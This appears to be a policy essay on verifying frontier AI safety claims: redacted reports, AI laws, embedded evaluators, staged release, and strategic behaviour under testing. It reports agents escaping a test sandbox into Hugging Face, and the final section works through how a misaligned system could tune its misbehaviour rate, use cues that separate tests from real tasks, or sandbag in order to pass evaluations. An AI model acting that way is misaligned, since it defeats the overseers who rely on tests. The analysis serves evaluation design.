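A low transparency score doesn't show that the missing results are bad. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but they also make it easier for other developers to hide bad results, much as people with no credit history make it easier for others to hide a bad one.

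Suppose half of all systems are safe, and developers of unsafe systems always redact the key section of their report. If developers of safe systems have to redact it 60% of the time for security reasons, a redaction only lowers the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 38%. If they had to redact it 10% of the time, the probability would fall to 9%.

An outsider who reads the redacted passages can resolve this ambiguity without making them public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. For this review, METR used a version of the report with five passages that the public can't see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. The public still has to trust the reviewer. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that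 outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, even though several independent bodies had evaluated the model.

A regulator could also use a rule proposed for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Developers would list every safety claim and the material needed to check it. If they publish the material, the claim gets full weight. If publication would be dangerous, they show the material to reviewers in confidence, and the claim gets somewhat less weight. If they won't show it even in confidence, they may still make the claim, but it can't support a conclusion that the system is safe enough to release. Developers could no longer withhold evidence without weakening their case for release. The rule would also count against a developer that really can't share its evidence, though confidential review should make such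 cases rare.

### What laws and pledges change

Several laws and voluntary commitments now change parts of this decision problem.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | What the developer hands over | Who can look for more | If the developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card alone | developer | what it likes | anyone, by testing the released system | readers may become suspicious |
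| EU AI Act | developer, within standards; the Commission can add its own | documents and information on request | the Commission and experts it appoints | fines |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | developer | summaries and reports of some incidents | in Illinois, independent auditors from 2028 | legal unless a specific duty applies |
| White House accord | left open | left open | an outside auditor or evaluator | no legal penalty |
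| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and the assessors, within an agreed scope | material within that scope | the assessors | at least one assessor may say so publicly |

The EU AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the accompanying Code of Practice calls for rigorous tests, methods that make it harder for a model to underperform deliberately, and safety margins for what the tests may have missed. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission request information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses access or supplies incomplete or misleading information.

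With these powers, the Commission could get a nearly complete file, but its requests have to specify what it wants. If it asks for the results of every test of a certain kind, a developer can't legally leave out the bad ones. Asking only about the tests in the system card will get it more detail on results the developer had already chosen to show.

The American state laws rely more on developers to disclose information themselves. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three laws define these incidents identically, and very narrowly. Three of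 the four kinds involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI was arguably not required to report this. Nobody was injured, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or whether the break-in showed a higher risk of catastrophe. To answer such questions, a regulator would need the details that a report is supposed to provide. Even when a developer must report an incident, it has to supply little more than the date and a short summary.

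Reporting duties can also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires a company only to report what it finds in a risk assessment, and sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. Such a company can avoid having a failed test at all, rather than hide one as the developer in the five-type example could. The remedy is to require the test as well as the report. The audits in Illinois may help if the auditors check whether a company ran the tests it should have.

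On 29 September 2026, several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The article adds that nobody has settled who pays the evaluators, how much they may see or whom they report to.

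None of these arrangements commits a government to a rule for accepting systems. The laws require developers to test or disclose, and governments can act afterwards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may deter other companies, but it comes too late to stop an unsafe system from being used.

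### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could find results that the developer would not have volunteered.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a team from METR such access and that METR would publish its assessments. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

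In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a different task.

- METR examines misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Apollo Research examines whether models secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months.
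- Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, this will take six weeks.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's terms give Apollo's researchers less access than employees have. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of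 the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge. The terms he quotes differ between assessors. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, so it has a real chance of finding something OpenAI had not thought of.

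How much a limited evaluator helps depends on who sets the limits. In the five-type example, an opponent improves the decision if it finds PF's failed test more than one time in seven. An evaluator who inspects a random quarter of the developer's records finds it more often than that. If the developer picks the quarter, the evaluator may find nothing, and a decision maker who is reassured by this would be better off without an evaluator.

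Some of Apollo's terms let readers see when evidence is missing. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It may also explain how redactions affect its findings. This is similar to the earlier model, where developers could blank out a run but not hide that it took place.

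Evaluators can learn from talking to a developer's employees only if those employees aren't afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to Formosa Deportiva, OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, evaluators who depend on conversations would learn less, even if their formal access stayed the same.

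### Permitting a system or requiring a limited release

A regulator and a developer can also disagree about a system even when neither is hiding anything. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), studies a regulator who is more worried about a system's harm to society than its developer is. Neither knows the true harm, and the regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is. Under the best policy, the regulator first permits full release or limits the system to a small number of users. She then looks at the results and either lets everyone use the system or makes the developer withdraw it.

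Let b be the benefit per user and h the harm to society that the regulator expects from each user. If b is at least h, she permits full release. Otherwise, she allows

m = κ · min{1, (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))}

users in the first stage. N is the size of the population, κ is the number of users that is certain to reveal how harmful the system is, and m users reveal it with probability (m/κ)^α. Λ is the gain per person that she expects from a better-informed decision later, divided by the loss h − b from each user now. (If the later period matters more than the first, Λ is larger in proportion.)

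For example, suppose a system could have a million users, each of whom gains 10. The harm per user is 4 if the system is safe and 24 if it is not. A test with 100,000 users always shows whether the system is safe. Assume also that α is 1/2 and that both periods matter equally.

| Regulator's probability that the system is safe | Expected net value per user | Users allowed at first | Chance of learning the answer |
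|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +2 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 50% | −4 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 20% | −10 | 36,000 | 60% |
| 10% | −12 | 6,250 | 25% |

A very worried regulator still allows a small test, because its few users do little damage and the result could benefit a million people. But she keeps the test so small that she will probably learn nothing.

Economists often recommend making companies pay for the harm they cause, which would work here if the regulator and the developer agreed on how likely the system was to be safe. Suppose instead that the regulator gives it a 20% chance of being safe and the developer gives it 80%. A developer that has to pay for any harm afterwards expects to gain 2 per user and releases the system to everyone. If the regulator instead charges 20 per user in advance, the harm she expects, the developer runs a test first. But it tests on 100,000 people instead of 36,000,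 because it is too confident of a good result. She could correct the charge if she knew what the developer believed, but a developer would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Limiting the number of users avoids this difficulty. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each will serve as many users as she allows, and she doesn't need to ask what it believes. She also doesn't need to commit in advance to a second-stage decision, because at that point she does what looks best given the results.

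Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of such a test. Their policy requires a release that the developer can reverse. If the release is irreversible, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, the regulator has to permit or forbid the system at the outset.

The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results. Guerreiro and colleagues state that it concerns honest disagreement, not hidden information. In the last three rows of the table, a developer that controlled the results would gain nothing by hiding a bad one, because the regulator withdraws the system unless she sees a good one. But if results depended partly on luck, the developer could run the test in several regions and report only the best result. A regulator who uses this policy should therefore make sure she receives the results directly.

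### When the system recognises the test

Even complete results can mislead if the system behaves differently during a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The paper's argument holds even if an AI system has no desires, as long as it acts as if it were pursuing a goal.

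They illustrate the problem with a coding assistant that may be misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write insecure code after release. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. It gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks, releases it only if all the code is secure, and then uses it for 10,000 tasks. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. How strongly a perfect test record supports alignment depends on how a misaligned assistant behaves during the tests.

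If a misaligned system writes insecure code in a fixed 1% of tasks, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing, so a perfect record is excellent evidence of safety. But if the system can always recognise a test, it writes secure code until its release and insecure code afterwards, and a perfect record is no evidence that it is safe.

The third possibility is that the system can't tell tests from real use. It has to choose one probability p of writing insecure code on any task. If it gains only from insecure code after its release, it maximises

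(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p,

the chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure programs it can expect to write. The best p is 1/1,001. A misaligned system then passes 37% of the time and, if it passes, goes on to write about ten insecure programs.

A perfect record is much weaker evidence here than with a fixed 1% rate of misbehavior. Its likelihood ratio is only 1/0.37, or 2.7, so it reduces the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%. Extra tests hardly change that probability, because a misaligned system responds to them by misbehaving less often.

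| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned system passes | Probability of misalignment after a perfect record | Insecure programs if a misaligned system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 27% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 27% | 1 |

Running more tests therefore doesn't make a company more certain that its system is aligned, but it does limit the damage a misaligned system could do. Anyone designing an acceptance rule based on such tests should ask how much harm a system could do and still be likely to pass.

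The numbers depend heavily on what the system gains. If secure code after release is worth even a thousandth as much to it as insecure code, its best choice in this model is never to write insecure code. If it instead loses a hundredth as much from secure code as it gains from insecure code, it misbehaves so often that the tests will almost certainly catch it. An evaluator who doesn't know the system's goals can't rely on the 37%. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about such simple models as results about real systems.

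Small clues that distinguish tests from real tasks can make the tests useless. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain something that never appears in a test, such as a reference to a very recent event. The system can then write insecure code only when it sees that clue and secure code otherwise. It always passes and writes about 100 insecure programs, however many tests are run. If some tests contain clues that they are tests, the evaluator should count only the tests without such clues. If 999 of the 1,000 tests contain them, she has effectively run one test. The system then does best by writing insecure code in half of the tasks without a clue. It passes 50% of the time and, if it passes, writes about 5,000 insecure programs.

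The evaluator can respond by making tests more realistic or by restricting the system to tasks that resemble the tests. Neither helps against harm she fails to recognise. If a misaligned system can write subtly flawed code that looks secure to her, it will do so both during tests and afterwards, and she will record no failures.

Safety cases are also vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, because a system that does badly on a test of dangerous skills may be holding back, even though one that does well certainly has those skills. A strategic system can most easily undermine the argument that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, since that argument relies on bad results.

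Experiments show that real models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models may also recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time.

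If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its developer could make it look safer by choosing tests it is likely to recognise, even while reporting every result. The decision maker therefore needs to know how each result changes when the system no longer treats the task as a test. Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators be able to check this in the same ways as the developer's own staff, including with access to the model's full reasoning and internal activity.
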